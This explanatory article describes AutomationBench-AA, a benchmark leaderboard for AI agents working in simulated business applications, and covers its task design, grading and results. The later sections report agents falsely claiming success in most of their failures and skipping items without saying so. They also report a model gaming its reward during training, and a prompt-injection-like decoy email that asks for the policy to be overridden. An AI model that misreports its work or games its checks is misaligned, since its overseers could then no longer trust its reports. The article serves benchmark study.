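# AutomationBench-AA: Artificial Analysis's leaderboard for AI agents on simulated business software

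## What Artificial Analysis launched, and who is behind it

AutomationBench-AA is a public leaderboard that ranks AI systems by how well they do office tasks in simulated business software. Artificial Analysis, a company that measures AI models, launched it on July 6, 2026 with Zapier, the automation company that wrote the tasks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026), each model is tested on 657 private tasks in finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and customer support. The tasks use simulated versions of 40 applications, including Gmail, Google Sheets, Slack, Salesforce, Zendesk, Jira and HubSpot. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 48.6%, 0.1 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. As of early December 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Neon leads with 79.3% on Artificial Analysis' live results page, *AutomationBench-AA*.

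Programs like Gmail and Salesforce are SaaS ("software as a service") applications, which are business software that people use over the internet. The leaderboard compares AI agents, which are language models that work through a task by calling software tools over many turns. An agent can look up an address and send an email, while a chatbot only drafts the text for a person to send.

### An email to the right team and to no other

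A worked example on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* begins with a request for the agent to mark the newly closed Meridian Corp Platform Deal as won and send the news to the right team.

The sales database holds three deals with nearly the same name. One spreadsheet lists the customer's tier as "Mid-Market" in a December row and "Enterprise" in a January row, and the newer row applies. Another lists two exchange rates, and an agent that uses the outdated one will report a €120,000 deal as $132,000 instead of $156,000. The rules for whom to notify are in an email in the inbox. The executive team must be notified of Enterprise deals, and the support escalation team must be notified too if the customer has a serious support case open. The customer, Meridian, has one filed under its parent account. The agent can't ask anyone for help.

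The agent works through each application's REST API, the web interface that programs use to read and change its data, instead of clicking through windows as a person would. Each endpoint in an API is an address for one kind of request, such as posting a message in Slack or reading a block of cells in Google Sheets. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), Zapier's paper on the test, reports about 500 endpoints across 47 applications. (Artificial Analysis counts 40 applications, presumably because the private tasks don't use the other seven.) The agent has to find the endpoints it needs with a tool that searches the documentation by keyword and returns the five closest matches. It sends requests with a second tool. The agent has at most 50 turns, but it can call several tools in a single turn.

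The agent is graded only on the final state, which is the data in all the simulated applications when it stops. Its closing message to the user doesn't count. Code checks the final state against a list of yes-or-no assertions, and the Meridian task has six. The right deal must be marked as won. The executive team must have an email with the deal's name, the tier and the figure of $156,000, and the escalation team must have the same details. The other three assertions are that no such email went to the vice-president of sales, the small-business team or the general sales address.

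In Artificial Analysis's terms, an objective is an assertion that the agent must make true, and a guardrail is one that is true at the start and that the agent must not make false. By that definition, "No win notice to the small-business team" is a guardrail. Shepard and Salimans included negative assertions like this one because an agent could otherwise score well by emailing the whole company. Zapier wrote nearly 12,000 assertions for the 657 tasks, or about 18 per task.

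Many other tests of office work use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's work. Shepard and Salimans decided against one because they wanted scores to be nearly the same on every run and not to depend on another model's judgment. The code checks for exact strings and structured fields, so it can confirm that the email to the executives contains "$156,000", but not that the email is polite or pleasant to read.

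### Private tasks and reasoning effort

Zapier divides its tasks into 600 public ones, which anyone can download, and 657 private ones, which it withholds and uses for leaderboards. A lab could train a model on published tasks, and a high score would then partly measure memorization. Clifton (2026), in *Introducing AutomationBench*, says the split lets model makers get validated results without training on the full evaluation. Shepard and Salimans also added some difficulties to the private tasks, so a model's result on the public set doesn't reliably predict its place on the leaderboard.

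Because the private tasks are secret, outsiders can't check them for mistakes, and the sample tasks that Artificial Analysis displays all come from the public set. The private tasks also aren't completely secret, because running a lab's closed model on a task requires sending the task's text to the servers that host the model. The assertions don't have to be sent.

Entries on the leaderboard carry a label such as "high", "xhigh" or "max" after the model's name. This is the reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before it acts, and the same model can appear several times at different settings. The setting can make a large difference. In the results that Shepard and Salimans published in April, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 completed 7.6% of tasks at high effort, at an average cost of $1.93 per task, and 1.2% with reasoning switched off, at $0.19 per task. At the top of the current leaderboard,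 the setting makes almost no difference for Gemini 4 Neon, which scores 79.3% at xhigh and 79.2% at high.

### Zapier, which wrote the test

Zapier sells workflow automation software. A customer sets up a rule, such as messaging the team in Slack whenever a new sales lead comes in from Facebook, and the software carries it out. By Clifton's figures, Zapier handles more than 2 billion tasks a month from 3.7 million companies and connects to over 9,000 applications, so few firms have a better view of what businesses try to automate.

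Clifton, Zapier's director of product, announced AutomationBench on April 20, 2026. Zapier had built it to help decide which models to deploy in its own products, and found that existing benchmarks did not measure whether a model could finish a piece of work. It then released the test for model makers and other companies to use. Zapier keeps its own leaderboard, and model makers can ask the company for a verified run on the private tasks.

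Zapier has a commercial stake in the benchmark. It sells AI agents as well as older kinds of automation, and its leaderboard page ends by inviting readers to try the latest models in Zapier. It has no obvious reason to favour one lab over another, since it offers models from several. The choice of subject could introduce a subtler bias, because AutomationBench treats useful office work as coordinating many applications through their APIs, and Zapier sells that kind of coordination. The benchmark is less informative for a company that mostly wants an agent to write good reports.

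Artificial Analysis runs AutomationBench-AA with raw APIs, so on this point the set-up doesn't favor the sponsor, Zapier. Shepard and Salimans also built a version of the test in which agents use tools based on Zapier's ready-made actions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 12.8% with those tools, up from 9.6% with raw APIs.

### Artificial Analysis, which runs the models

Artificial Analysis began in 2023 as a side project of Micah Hill-Smith, a former McKinsey consultant, and George Cameron, who had worked in strategy consulting. In Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview from January, Hill-Smith recalls that he was building a research assistant for lawyers in which every component needed a model, but nobody was independently measuring which models were good enough, fast enough and cheap enough. The two put their measurements on a website in January 2024. The company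 is based in San Francisco, had just over 20 staff at the time of the interview, and has benchmarked more than 500 models.

The founders decided early to run every test themselves because labs were reporting scores obtained in incompatible ways. For example, Hill-Smith says Google gave Gemini 1.0 Ultra 32 worked examples in every topic to beat GPT-4 on a well-known knowledge test.

Artificial Analysis's website is free. It earns money from large companies, which subscribe to reports that help them choose among AI products, and from AI developers, which pay for private benchmarks whose results stay off the public site. It also offers workshops, strategic advice, access to its data and, for model labs, "launch support". Hill-Smith says no one pays to be on the website. But a lab on the leaderboard can also be a paying client, and readers have to take the company's word that it keeps the two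 sides of the business separate.

Artificial Analysis says its investors include Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Andrew Ng, Adam D'Angelo, Clem Delangue, Guillermo Rauch, Charlie Songhurst and Shawn Wang. Friedman and Gross provided its seed round. Standout, a jobs site and so a weak source for such figures, puts the total raised at $3.5 million. Standout also lists the backers' other affiliations, including Meta for Friedman, OpenAI for D'Angelo, Amazon for Ng and Hugging Face for Delangue. Several of those companies make models that Artificial Analysis ranks. Because they compete with one another, bias towards any one of them is less likely, but still possible. The fullest public account of how Artificial Analysis guards its independence is the founders' Latent Space interview, which was hosted by Wang, one of their investors.

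### What "independent" means here

The independence that Hill-Smith describes is mainly independence from the labs. A lab that wants a score before a release may give Artificial Analysis private access to the model, but there is no guarantee that the public will later get the same model. Under what it calls a mystery shopper policy, the company registers accounts that don't carry its name and repeats the tests through them, so that the lab can't tell who is running them. Hill-Smith says no lab has objected, because each wants to be sure its competitors can't cheat either.

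AutomationBench-AA is only partly independent of Zapier. Artificial Analysis describes the launch as a partnership, and a caption on its results page credits Zapier with developing the benchmark and itself with running it independently. Zapier wrote the requests, the simulated applications and the assertions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis runs each task once, sorts Zapier's assertions into objectives and guardrails, and decides how to turn them into a headline number. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that no lab reported its own result and that Zapier did not run the models, but any mistakes in Zapier's tasks carry over. For example, if an assertion contains the wrong dollar figure, an agent that calculates the right one will lose credit on both Zapier's leaderboard and AutomationBench-AA.

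The largest thing Artificial Analysis added is a different headline score, which the "-AA" in the name marks. Zapier counts a task only if the agent gets everything right, while Artificial Analysis gives partial credit unless the agent breaks a guardrail. On the same 657 tasks, the best result Zapier lists is 56.32%, while the best on AutomationBench-AA is 79.3%.

In September 2026 Artificial Analysis added AutomationBench-AA to its Intelligence Index, the composite score it uses to rank models overall. The test replaced one on customer support in banking and counts for 5% of the index. Part of its appeal was that Zapier's tasks are private. The swap raised the share of the index that rests on unpublished questions or answers from 40% to 45%.

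## One task from request to grade: the double-booked meeting

Shepard and Salimans print one of their sales tasks in the appendix to their paper, with the user's request, the starting data, the traps and every check. The agent has to resolve a conflict between two meetings. The task is small enough that a reader can work out by hand which mistakes would make an agent fail and which would go undetected.

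### The request and the starting data

The user tells the agent that a Zoom meeting and a Google Calendar event overlap at 2:00 p.m. on February 20, 2026. The agent must look up the meeting priority policy in a spreadsheet, decide which event has priority, and mark the other as rescheduled by putting [RESCHEDULED] in front of its title. Then it must post a summary in the Slack channel #ops-updates that says which event was kept, which was rescheduled, and the IDs of both.

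Rescheduling here only means changing a title. The user doesn't ask for a new time, and none of the checks looks at one.

When the agent starts, the simulated company has four Zoom meetings and three calendar events:

| Application | Title | Start (UTC) | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom | Q1 Product Review – External | 14:00 | Two external registrants |
| Zoom | Product Review – Internal | 10:00 | Agenda: "PRIORITY: Must attend" |
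| Zoom | Partner Onboarding – PRIORITY | 15:00 | Agenda also contains "PRIORITY" |
| Zoom | [RESCHEDULED] Q4 Pipeline Review | 14:00 | Already has the prefix |
| Calendar | Executive Strategy Session | 14:00 | Attendees: the CTO and a manager |
| Calendar | Team Standup | 9:00 | Attendees: the team |
| Calendar | APAC Sales Sync | 19:00 | Description mentions "2:00PM PST" |

There is also the policy spreadsheet, one email in the inbox, and two empty Slack channels, #ops-updates and #general.

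The conflicting meetings are the external product review and the Executive Strategy Session. Most of the other records are distractors. An agent searching by name could pick the internal product review, which is four hours earlier. Searching for "PRIORITY", which does matter under the policy, could lead it to the internal review or the partner onboarding. The pipeline review is harder to rule out because it also starts at 14:00. The agent has to infer from the prefix that somebody has already dealt with that meeting, and leave it alone rather than add the prefix again.

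The user gives no time zone, while the records are in UTC. Shepard and Salimans planted "2:00PM PST" in the description of the APAC Sales Sync so that a careless agent would mistake it for the 2:00 event. The decoy is slightly odd, since 2:00 p.m. PST is 22:00 UTC and the event starts at 19:00 UTC, which is 2:00 p.m. in New York. The agent doesn't need to sort this out to get the answer, because the previous Zoom meeting starts four hours before the sales sync and there is no clash at that hour.

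Some of this is revealed by the event IDs, which are evt_conflict_001 for the strategy session and evt_tz_trap_001 for the sales sync. An agent that reads the calendar sees both, and a capable model could use them as hints, or at least conclude that it is being tested. Outsiders can't tell whether the private tasks have the same weakness.

The paper simplifies this example for print, and it contains less irrelevant data than is usual for the benchmark. The paper's other printed task, about a fire drill, mixes the relevant records with irrelevant ones: 30 emails, 15 spreadsheet rows and 20 Slack messages.

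### Why the Executive Strategy Session wins

The spreadsheet ranks meetings by four rules, highest first:

1. The meeting has a C-level attendee (CTO, CEO, CFO, COO or CIO).
2. The agenda or description contains "PRIORITY".
3. The meeting includes external attendees.
4. The meeting is internal and has no special flags.

The CTO is attending the strategy session, so it falls under rule 1. The product review has two external registrants and no "PRIORITY" in its agenda, so it falls under rule 3. The strategy session therefore takes priority, and the agent must rename the product review. A person using common sense might well have chosen the other way, since companies often keep a meeting with outside partners in place and move an internal one.

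An outside partner also emailed on the afternoon of February 19 to claim that the product review is "critical" and to ask the company to move the strategy session instead. But according to a note in the spreadsheet, only emails from internal leadership can amend the rules, and the agent must ignore requests from external partners.

The user never mentions email, so an agent could complete the task without opening the inbox or encountering this trap. But an agent that has read the note has good reason to check the inbox, because an email from leadership could have changed the ranking. The trap mainly affects agents that check the inbox and then act too readily on what they find there.

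This part of the task comes close to prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that an agent will read. The spreadsheet and the email both contain instructions, and the agent should follow only those in the spreadsheet. Shepard and Salimans saw that obeying a policy document could look like falling for an injection, so they mention the policy documents explicitly in the requests to let a cautious model know it should consult them. In this task the user mentions the spreadsheet but not the email, which seems a fair way to distinguish the instructions the agent should follow from those it should ignore.

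### Finding endpoints with Search

Search, the keyword tool, covers only the descriptions of endpoints, so the agent has to use the other tool, Execute, to see any meetings.

Search ranks the descriptions with BM25, a long-established formula that scores each description by the query words it contains. A word that occurs in few descriptions, such as "Zoom", counts for more than a common one, such as "list". Repeating a word raises the score by less each time, and a match counts for less in a long description than in a short one. BM25 ignores word order and meaning. If a description contains "update a meeting" and the agent searches for "rename a call", the two share no useful word, so the right endpoint may be missing from the five results, in which case the agent has to try other words.

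Shepard and Salimans list seven endpoints that matter for the meeting task. Five of them only read data:

- list the Zoom meetings
- find the calendars' IDs
- list the events in a calendar
- look through the inbox
- read cells in the policy spreadsheet

Of the other two, one updates a Zoom meeting and one posts a Slack message. The user names Zoom, Google Calendar and Slack, but says only that the policy is in "the spreadsheet". The endpoint for reading cells needs a spreadsheet ID and a range, and the published request includes neither.

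### Reading and changing data with Execute

Execute imitates an ordinary web request, and the agent fills in three things:

- **Method:** the kind of request. GET reads data, POST usually creates something, and PATCH changes part of an existing record.
- **Address:** the endpoint, with the ID of a particular record if the request needs one.
- **Body:** the data to send, which a GET request usually doesn't need.

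To rename the product review, the agent sends a PATCH request to the meeting's address, which includes its ID, 1234567890. The body has one field, "topic", containing the new title. To post the summary, the agent sends a POST request to Slack's message endpoint, with the channel and the text in the body.

The real Zoom works the same way, and a small error in the address can make an update fail. In *Update Meeting through API Not Working*, a post on Zoom's community forum, Nate1 describes sending a PATCH request with a new topic and a valid meeting ID. Zoom answered with code 200, which normally means success, but the title didn't change. Another user pointed out that the address had an extra "users/me" in the middle. An agent that treats a 200 as proof that the update worked could miss this error. Reading the meeting again would show whether the title had changed.

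### Simulated databases without a login

Execute reads or changes a small local database, so no request reaches the real Zoom or Slack. Shepard and Salimans built the database with Pydantic, a Python library that checks each record against a declared structure. According to Zapier, the database is freshly filled with a company's data at the start of each task, so every model begins with the same records.

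The simulation has some of the same difficulties as real APIs. A long list arrives one page at a time, so an agent that reads only the first page can miss the record it needs. A request with a mistake, such as a missing required field, fails and returns an error code in the 400s, as it would with many real services. *4xx Client Error* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), a section of the standard for web requests, defines these codes as a sign that the caller seems to have made the error. It also recommends that the reply explain the problem and whether it is temporary or permanent. An agent that reads the explanation can often correct its request and try again.

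Shepard and Salimans left the login out of the simulation. According to Slack's *chat.postMessage method*, the documentation for the real message call, a caller must send an authentication token with permission to post. A new Slack app must request an additional permission before it can post in every public channel. The real service also returns errors such as "channel_not_found" for an invalid channel and "no_text" for an empty message, and it generally lets an app post about one message per second in a channel.

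Leaving out the login makes the task easier because the agent never has to deal with an expired token or a missing permission. But it also removes a protection that a real company could use, such as denying the agent access to #general. In the simulation, nothing stops the agent from posting there or renaming any meeting. Models therefore probably make damaging mistakes more often on this test than they would in a company that sets permissions carefully.

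### Turns and standard instructions

A turn can contain several tool calls, so the 50-turn limit allows more than 50 calls. On the meeting task, an agent that has found the endpoints could list the Zoom meetings, look up the calendars, read the policy and open the inbox in a single turn. It needs another turn to list the events, because that request requires a calendar's ID. The rename and the Slack post can share a turn, since the agent already has both IDs. In Artificial Analysis's July runs, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 35 tool calls in 14 turns per task. In Zapier's first runs, fewer than ten tasks hit the turn limit.

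Shepard and Salimans also give the agent standard instructions before the user's request, telling it not to ask clarifying questions and to make reasonable assumptions where necessary. So when the agent finds two Zoom meetings at 14:00, it can't ask the user which one they meant, as many people would.

Another instruction is that the agent's messages and records should list only the items it acted on, and not name or explain the ones it skipped. The likely reason is that when grading code searches a message for a forbidden name, it can't distinguish "I emailed Meridian Solutions" from "I did not email Meridian Solutions". The rule makes the checks more reliable, but it's odd to ask this of an assistant, because a manager would probably like to know that a partner had asked for an exception and that the agent had turned it down.

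Read literally, the instruction also conflicts with the meeting task. The agent doesn't change the Executive Strategy Session, so it should leave the session out of the summary, which would make it fail two checks. But the user explicitly asked for both meetings, and a sensible agent will follow the more specific request.

### The eleven checks

When the agent stops, code reads the final state and runs eleven assertions. Shepard and Salimans put five of them under "must pass":

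- The external product review's title is now "[RESCHEDULED] Q1 Product Review – External".
- The calendar event's title is still "Executive Strategy Session".
- A message in #ops-updates contains "Executive Strategy Session".
- A message in #ops-updates contains the Zoom meeting's ID, 1234567890.
- A message in #ops-updates contains the calendar event's ID, evt_conflict_001.

They put six under "must not occur":

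- The title of the Executive Strategy Session contains [RESCHEDULED].
- The title of the internal product review has changed.
- The title of the partner onboarding has changed.
- The title of the pipeline review has changed, for instance because the agent added a second prefix.
- The title of the APAC Sales Sync has changed.
- There is a message in #general.

Artificial Analysis would classify one check differently. Shepard and Salimans list the title "Executive Strategy Session" under "must pass", but it is already correct when the agent begins, so checking it is a guardrail under the definitions in Artificial Analysis's methodology. That gives the task four objectives (the new title and the three pieces of text in Slack) and seven guardrails.

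Every check uses recorded data, as the benchmark's task rules require. If a task calls for judgment, the agent must record its decision in one of the applications, where code can find it. Here the agent decides which meeting takes priority and records that decision by adding the prefix to the other meeting.

### Why the route and the closing message don't count

The code doesn't check which requests the agent made or in what order. Shepard and Salimans say this is because several endpoints can produce the same result, and an agent should be free to choose its own method, such as making several changes at once. They also argue that businesses care about the effects on their data. An agent that updates the same record five times gets the same grade as one that updates it once, and the extra updates show up only in the reported cost.

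So an agent can pass for bad reasons. If it never opens the spreadsheet and guesses that the strategy session takes priority, it will be right, and no check can detect the guess. An agent also passes if it renames the strategy session, notices the mistake and restores the title, though in a real company the CTO might have seen the wrong title in the meantime.

It makes sense to ignore the agent's closing message, because automation often runs with nobody reading along. The Slack summary does count, because it is part of the data the agent leaves behind.

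### What exact text matching catches and misses

Checking for exact text makes the grading consistent, but on the meeting task it can fail a good summary and pass a bad one.

Suppose the agent renames the right meeting and then posts that "the exec strategy meeting keeps the 2:00 slot". Any colleague would understand, but the agent fails the check because the code doesn't find "Executive Strategy Session" in the message. Checking for the IDs this way is less harsh than it sounds, because the user asked for them. The user didn't explicitly ask for the meeting's title, but it is the natural way to name a meeting, and an agent that copies names from the records instead of paraphrasing them will avoid this failure.

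Suppose the agent renames the right meeting but swaps the winner and the loser in its summary, telling the whole channel the opposite of what it did. The message still contains the title and both IDs, so the agent passes all eleven checks, though a judge model would probably catch the error.

An agent that gives in to the partner's email fails the task. If it renames the strategy session and leaves the product review alone, it fails three checks: the product review has no prefix, the session's title has changed, and the session's title contains [RESCHEDULED]. The last two are guardrails, both broken by the same edit. The agent's Slack message can still pass all three text checks, because a summary of the wrong decision would include the same title and IDs as a summary of the right one.

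The guardrails also cover only the mistakes that Shepard and Salimans expected. None of the eleven checks concerns the Team Standup or outgoing email, so an agent could delete the standup, or email the partner to apologize for the CTO's schedule, and still pass. The count of broken guardrails can therefore understate the damage an agent did.

An agent that does nothing satisfies seven of the eleven checks, because all the guardrails are true at the start. It still fails the task, but a carelessly designed grader could easily reward inactivity. Zapier had a similar problem when it used the benchmark to train a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a reward for good results. *How Zapier Turned AutomationBench Into a Continuous Agent Improvement Loop*, a case study by Prime Intellect, whose software Zapier used, describes a run in which the model almost stopped calling the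 APIs but its reward stayed flat, because it was getting credit for work it hadn't done. Shepard and Salimans used the tricks that such runs exposed to tighten the grading.

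## Zapier's first test in April 2026: how the tasks were made and why models failed

Zapier sells a service for building AI agents. Shepard and Salimans collected workflows that customers had sent along with negative feedback about the service, looking for ones that are difficult to set up. They kept the general structure of each workflow and left out personal and confidential data. They grouped similar workflows, picked the relevant ones for each of the six business areas, and gave them to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT 5.3 Codex and Google's Gemini 3 as inspiration for new tasks. Then they went over the results many times for realism, difficulty and variety of applications.

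The tasks are invented, and the workflows behind them were unusually troublesome, since a workflow that Zapier's agents handled well was unlikely to enter this pool. A score on the benchmark therefore doesn't measure the share of office work that a model can do, though some readers took it that way. Mostly Serious' *What AutomationBench Says About AI Work* (2026), a consultancy's brief from the day after the release, has a headline saying that top models finish fewer than one in ten real business workflows.

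The three models that wrote the tasks are closely related to the three that later scored highest. Tasks written by a Google model might suit other Google models, for example because the phrasing is familiar. Shepard and Salimans acknowledge that synthetic data carries some risk of this kind. Using models from three labs probably balances any such advantage among those labs, but it doesn't help models from other labs.

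### Making easy tasks harder

Shepard and Salimans wanted few tasks that the smallest models could solve, so they hardened the ones that were too easy. They experimented to see what the models of the time found difficult, and settled on methods that include these:

- adding irrelevant data
- hiding key information until the agent makes the right tool call
- leaving it unclear which application holds a piece of information
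- giving wrong records names that resemble the right one's
- adding strict business rules, some of which override others

The fire drill task, the other example in the paper, combines most of these. The user asks the agent to find the latest unread email from the facilities team about a fire drill, create a matching task in Asana (a project management program), and tell a Slack channel once the task is created. The agent must first check a spreadsheet of rules about which emails to act on.

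Six emails look like candidates. The user has already read one, another is about a safety audit, and a third is from the maintenance team. The two newest are from facilities and about fire drills, but one contains "DRAFT — DO NOT ACTION" and the other "SUPERSEDED", and the spreadsheet rules out both. The right email is older, from 9:15 on January 28.

Without these traps, the agent would only have to read an email, create a task and post a message. An agent that skips the spreadsheet and uses the latest unread email about a fire drill creates the wrong task. Each trap is believable on its own, but an inbox that contains all of them is less believable.

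Shepard and Salimans chose the traps based on what current models got wrong, so the low initial scores were partly a result of the design. Scores could also rise quickly if models learned to expect those traps. The private tasks started from a similar mix to the public ones, but they have extra difficulties, which the paper doesn't name, meant to guard against this.

Later work suggests the worry was justified. Liu, Tang and Chen (2026), in *AssetForge*, had models write thousands of new tasks in AutomationBench's format and trained a fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 6,000 examples. Its strict pass rate on the 600 public tasks rose from 9.33% to 41.17%, about level with Claude Opus 4.8. Liu and colleagues checked their training data for overlap with the public tasks, so the model probably didn't memorize answers. It also improved on AppWorld, a test with other simulated applications,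 so some of what it learned was general. But such a large gain from training suggests that much of the difficulty in the public set comes from recurring patterns. Testing the model on the private tasks would show how much of the gain remains after the extra hardening.

### Three checks on the benchmark

A model scores zero on a broken task, just as it does on one that is too hard for it, so Shepard and Salimans needed evidence that the tasks were solvable. For each task, they wrote a hint sheet that lists the endpoints to call and gives clues about the parameters, which are details the agent must fill in, such as a record's ID or a new title. The sheets leave out the parameters' values because an agent that had them could skip the tool calls needed to find them. With the hints, even small models such as Anthropic's Haiku scored around 80–100%.

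For the second check, Shepard and Salimans built a separate set of 200 much easier tasks, which take one or two steps and have explicit instructions and no traps. Haiku scored 97% on these, compared with 1.5% on the benchmark itself. So the tools and the simulated applications work, and a small model can operate them. The check didn't include the hardened tasks, so it can't be used to judge whether those are sound.

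Those two checks look for tasks that are too hard to pass. The reinforcement-learning runs with Prime Intellect's software instead revealed ways to earn reward without doing the work, which led Zapier to tighten the grading. Shepard and Salimans also read samples of the tasks and repeatedly audited them for errors.

### The April results

Every model completed less than 10% of the private tasks in April. Shepard and Salimans reported these scores, which count a task as completed only if every check passes. The last column is the cost per task divided by the score.

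| Model and reasoning effort | Score | Cost per task | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 9.9% | $1.80 | $18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 9.6% | $0.54 | $6 |
| GPT 5.4 (high) | 7.6% | $1.93 | $25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (max) | 5.3% | $1.81 | $34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | $0.18 | $12 |
| GPT 5.4 (no reasoning) | 1.2% | $0.19 | $16 |

Opus's lead over Gemini is about two tasks. Each score comes from a single run, and Shepard and Salimans say that scores typically vary by up to 1% between runs, so the two models effectively tied. Gemini cost less than a third as much as Opus. Sonnet, which is normally cheaper than Opus, cost more per task at every effort setting because it generated many more tokens (the word fragments that labs charge for).

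The models also differed in how many turns and tool calls they used per task, but using more didn't go with better results. Opus averaged 12.6 turns and 29.8 tool calls, Gemini averaged 21.8 turns and 35.4 calls, and GPT 5.4 averaged 15.4 turns and 43.9 calls.

Scores also varied by department. On April 21, Mostly Serious recorded best scores of 18.0% in marketing, 10.0% in support and 8.3% in finance.

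### Different models solved different tasks

Opus and Gemini had nearly the same score but solved mostly different tasks. Shepard and Salimans measured the overlap with the Jaccard similarity, the number of tasks that both models solved divided by the number that at least one of them solved. It was 0.17, on a scale from 0 (no solved tasks in common) to 1 (exactly the same solved tasks). Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Opus solved, and Opus failed 70% of the tasks that Gemini solved. Given the models' scores, this means that about 3% of all the tasks were solved by both models and about 17% by at least one.

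The difference suggests that the two models are good at different things, though part of it could be luck. A model with a 30% chance of completing a task will complete it in some runs and fail it in others, so over hundreds of tasks its total can stay steady while the list of tasks it solves changes.

A later experiment on the public tasks gives some evidence for luck. In *Verify by Doing*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave an open model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, six attempts at each task and had an evaluator choose one without seeing the grades. The chosen attempts passed 31.2% of the time, compared with 22.3% for a single attempt, so the model must have solved a good number of tasks in some attempts and failed them in others. Shepard and Salimans don't report the overlap between two runs of the same model. If two runs of Opus overlapped by 0.4, for example, the overlap of 0.17 between Opus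 and Gemini would be a sign of real differences between the models, but it would be very weak evidence if the Opus runs overlapped by only 0.2.

### How much finding the endpoints matters

An agent has to find endpoints with a keyword search, so it might score low just because the search is hard to use. Shepard and Salimans tested this by changing the tools. One version replaces the raw APIs with tools based on Zapier's ready-made actions, which are probably easier for a model to use. A "limited" version supplies only the actions the task requires, so the agent doesn't have to search.

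| Tools | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw APIs | 9.6% | 1.5% |
| Zapier's actions | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Only the actions needed | 14.3% | 3.8% |

Better tools clearly help, but Gemini still failed about 86% of the tasks when it had exactly the tools it needed, so finding endpoints explains only a small part of the difficulty. The limited version may even overstate that part, because a list of the necessary actions also reveals which applications matter. For example, if the list includes reading a spreadsheet, the agent knows to look in a spreadsheet.

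Haiku's results are more informative. It completed 3.8% of tasks when given only the right tools, but roughly 80% or more with a hint sheet. The hint sheet also identifies the endpoints, but giving Haiku the right tools barely helped, so most of the jump must come from the rest of the sheet, which lays out the steps and gives clues about what to fill in. In April, then, the models mainly lacked the ability to work out which records to use, which rules applied, and what else needed doing.

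### How the agents failed

Shepard and Salimans describe three common mistakes, without saying how often each occurred.

Agents gave up too early when looking for data. If a general search found nothing, they tended to assume the data was in its usual place. For example, an agent might look for a customer's details in the sales database when they were in a Google Sheet. Data in unexpected places was one of the difficulties that Shepard and Salimans deliberately built into the tasks.

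Agents also skipped items. When a task involved 12 emails or eight leads, they often handled some correctly and then wrote a summary as if they had handled all of them. This failure is harder to attribute to the hardening, because finishing a list is a basic part of office work. Under Zapier's scoring, a single missed lead fails the whole task.

Agents also paraphrased or left out text they had been told to include, which fails the exact-text checks. Shepard and Salimans say the instructions were precise, which would make these failures the agents' fault.

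Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) independently examined the same problems in *Object-Oriented Harness*. They ran a newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 300 public tasks and had an AI agent group the runs by what had gone wrong. In one group of runs, the agent never made a change that the task required. Another group involved tasks that needed arithmetic or date calculations, and came from five of the six departments. Some agents also kept sending badly formed queries after getting errors.

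The AI agent then wrote specialized harnesses for these groups, meaning the code around a model that sets its instructions, tools and order of work. One harness checks for missing changes, warns the model when it is running out of turns, and explains error messages. On 300 other public tasks, the harnesses raised the strict pass rate from 25.4% to 37.2% without changing the model. So a fair share of the failures were lapses that a checklist could catch. Some of the gain may be specific to AutomationBench, though, because the harnesses were developed using its grades.

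### False reports of success

In most failed runs, the agent reported success. Shepard and Salimans found this in 72% of Opus's failures, 84% of GPT 5.4's and 91% of Gemini's.

Since the models failed over 90% of the tasks, these figures mean that their reports of success were very unreliable. If each model also reported success whenever it had succeeded, then Opus was right about one time in eight when it said it had finished, Gemini about one time in ten, and GPT 5.4 about one time in eleven. The grading ignores the closing message, so a model that failed a task got the same score whether it falsely reported success or admitted "I couldn't find the customer's tier".

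An agent can make a false report without being dishonest or careless. For example, an agent that falls for a decoy and updates the wrong deal hasn't detected its mistake. But when an agent handles nine of 12 emails and reports that it has handled them all, its own record of the work contradicts the report. Shepard and Salimans' percentages don't separate these two kinds of false report.

The standard instruction not to mention skipped items may also have raised the percentages. An agent that applies it to its closing message will leave out the leads it never got to, which makes the work sound more complete than it was.

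Other tests have found the same behavior at varying rates. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied nearly 10,000 runs of a customer-service test called tau2-bench. Agents falsely claimed success in a little under half of their failures on airline and retail tasks, but in only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also act and check the result. Advani warns that telecom alone isn't enough to show that the checking lowered the rate. On AppWorld, the rate was 75.8% among agents that reported a status. Zapier's figures are near the high end of this range. One possible reason is that agents on tau2-bench can hand a problem to a human, which Advani counts as an honest failure, while Zapier's agents have nobody to hand it to.

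Newer models still skip items without saying so. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files (*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, 2026). They counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line unique to it. In 67.9% of runs the agent left at least one file unopened, and in 80.4% of those runs it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened everything. The agents could have finished the job, since the tasks had no decoys and the files fit within the models' memory.

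In Advani's tests, having a second model read through the agent's work didn't reliably catch false successes. No judge model scored above 0.65 at telling them from real ones in tau2-bench, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Confident language tended to mislead the judges. Checking the data in the applications seems more promising. In Lin and colleagues' full method, an evaluator inspects the applications after each attempt, and both the agent's instructions and the evaluator's are revised between rounds. The pass rate on the public tasks rose from 22.3% for a single attempt to 37.0%. Without the inspection it was 34.3%, so most of the gain came from the extra attempts and revisions.

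### Could some of the tasks be impossible?

Shepard and Salimans acknowledge that tasks written by models may be unrealistic or impossible. They inspected samples because the tasks were too numerous and complex for people to review every one in a reasonable time. They say there is still room for improvement and that they plan to keep fixing bugs.

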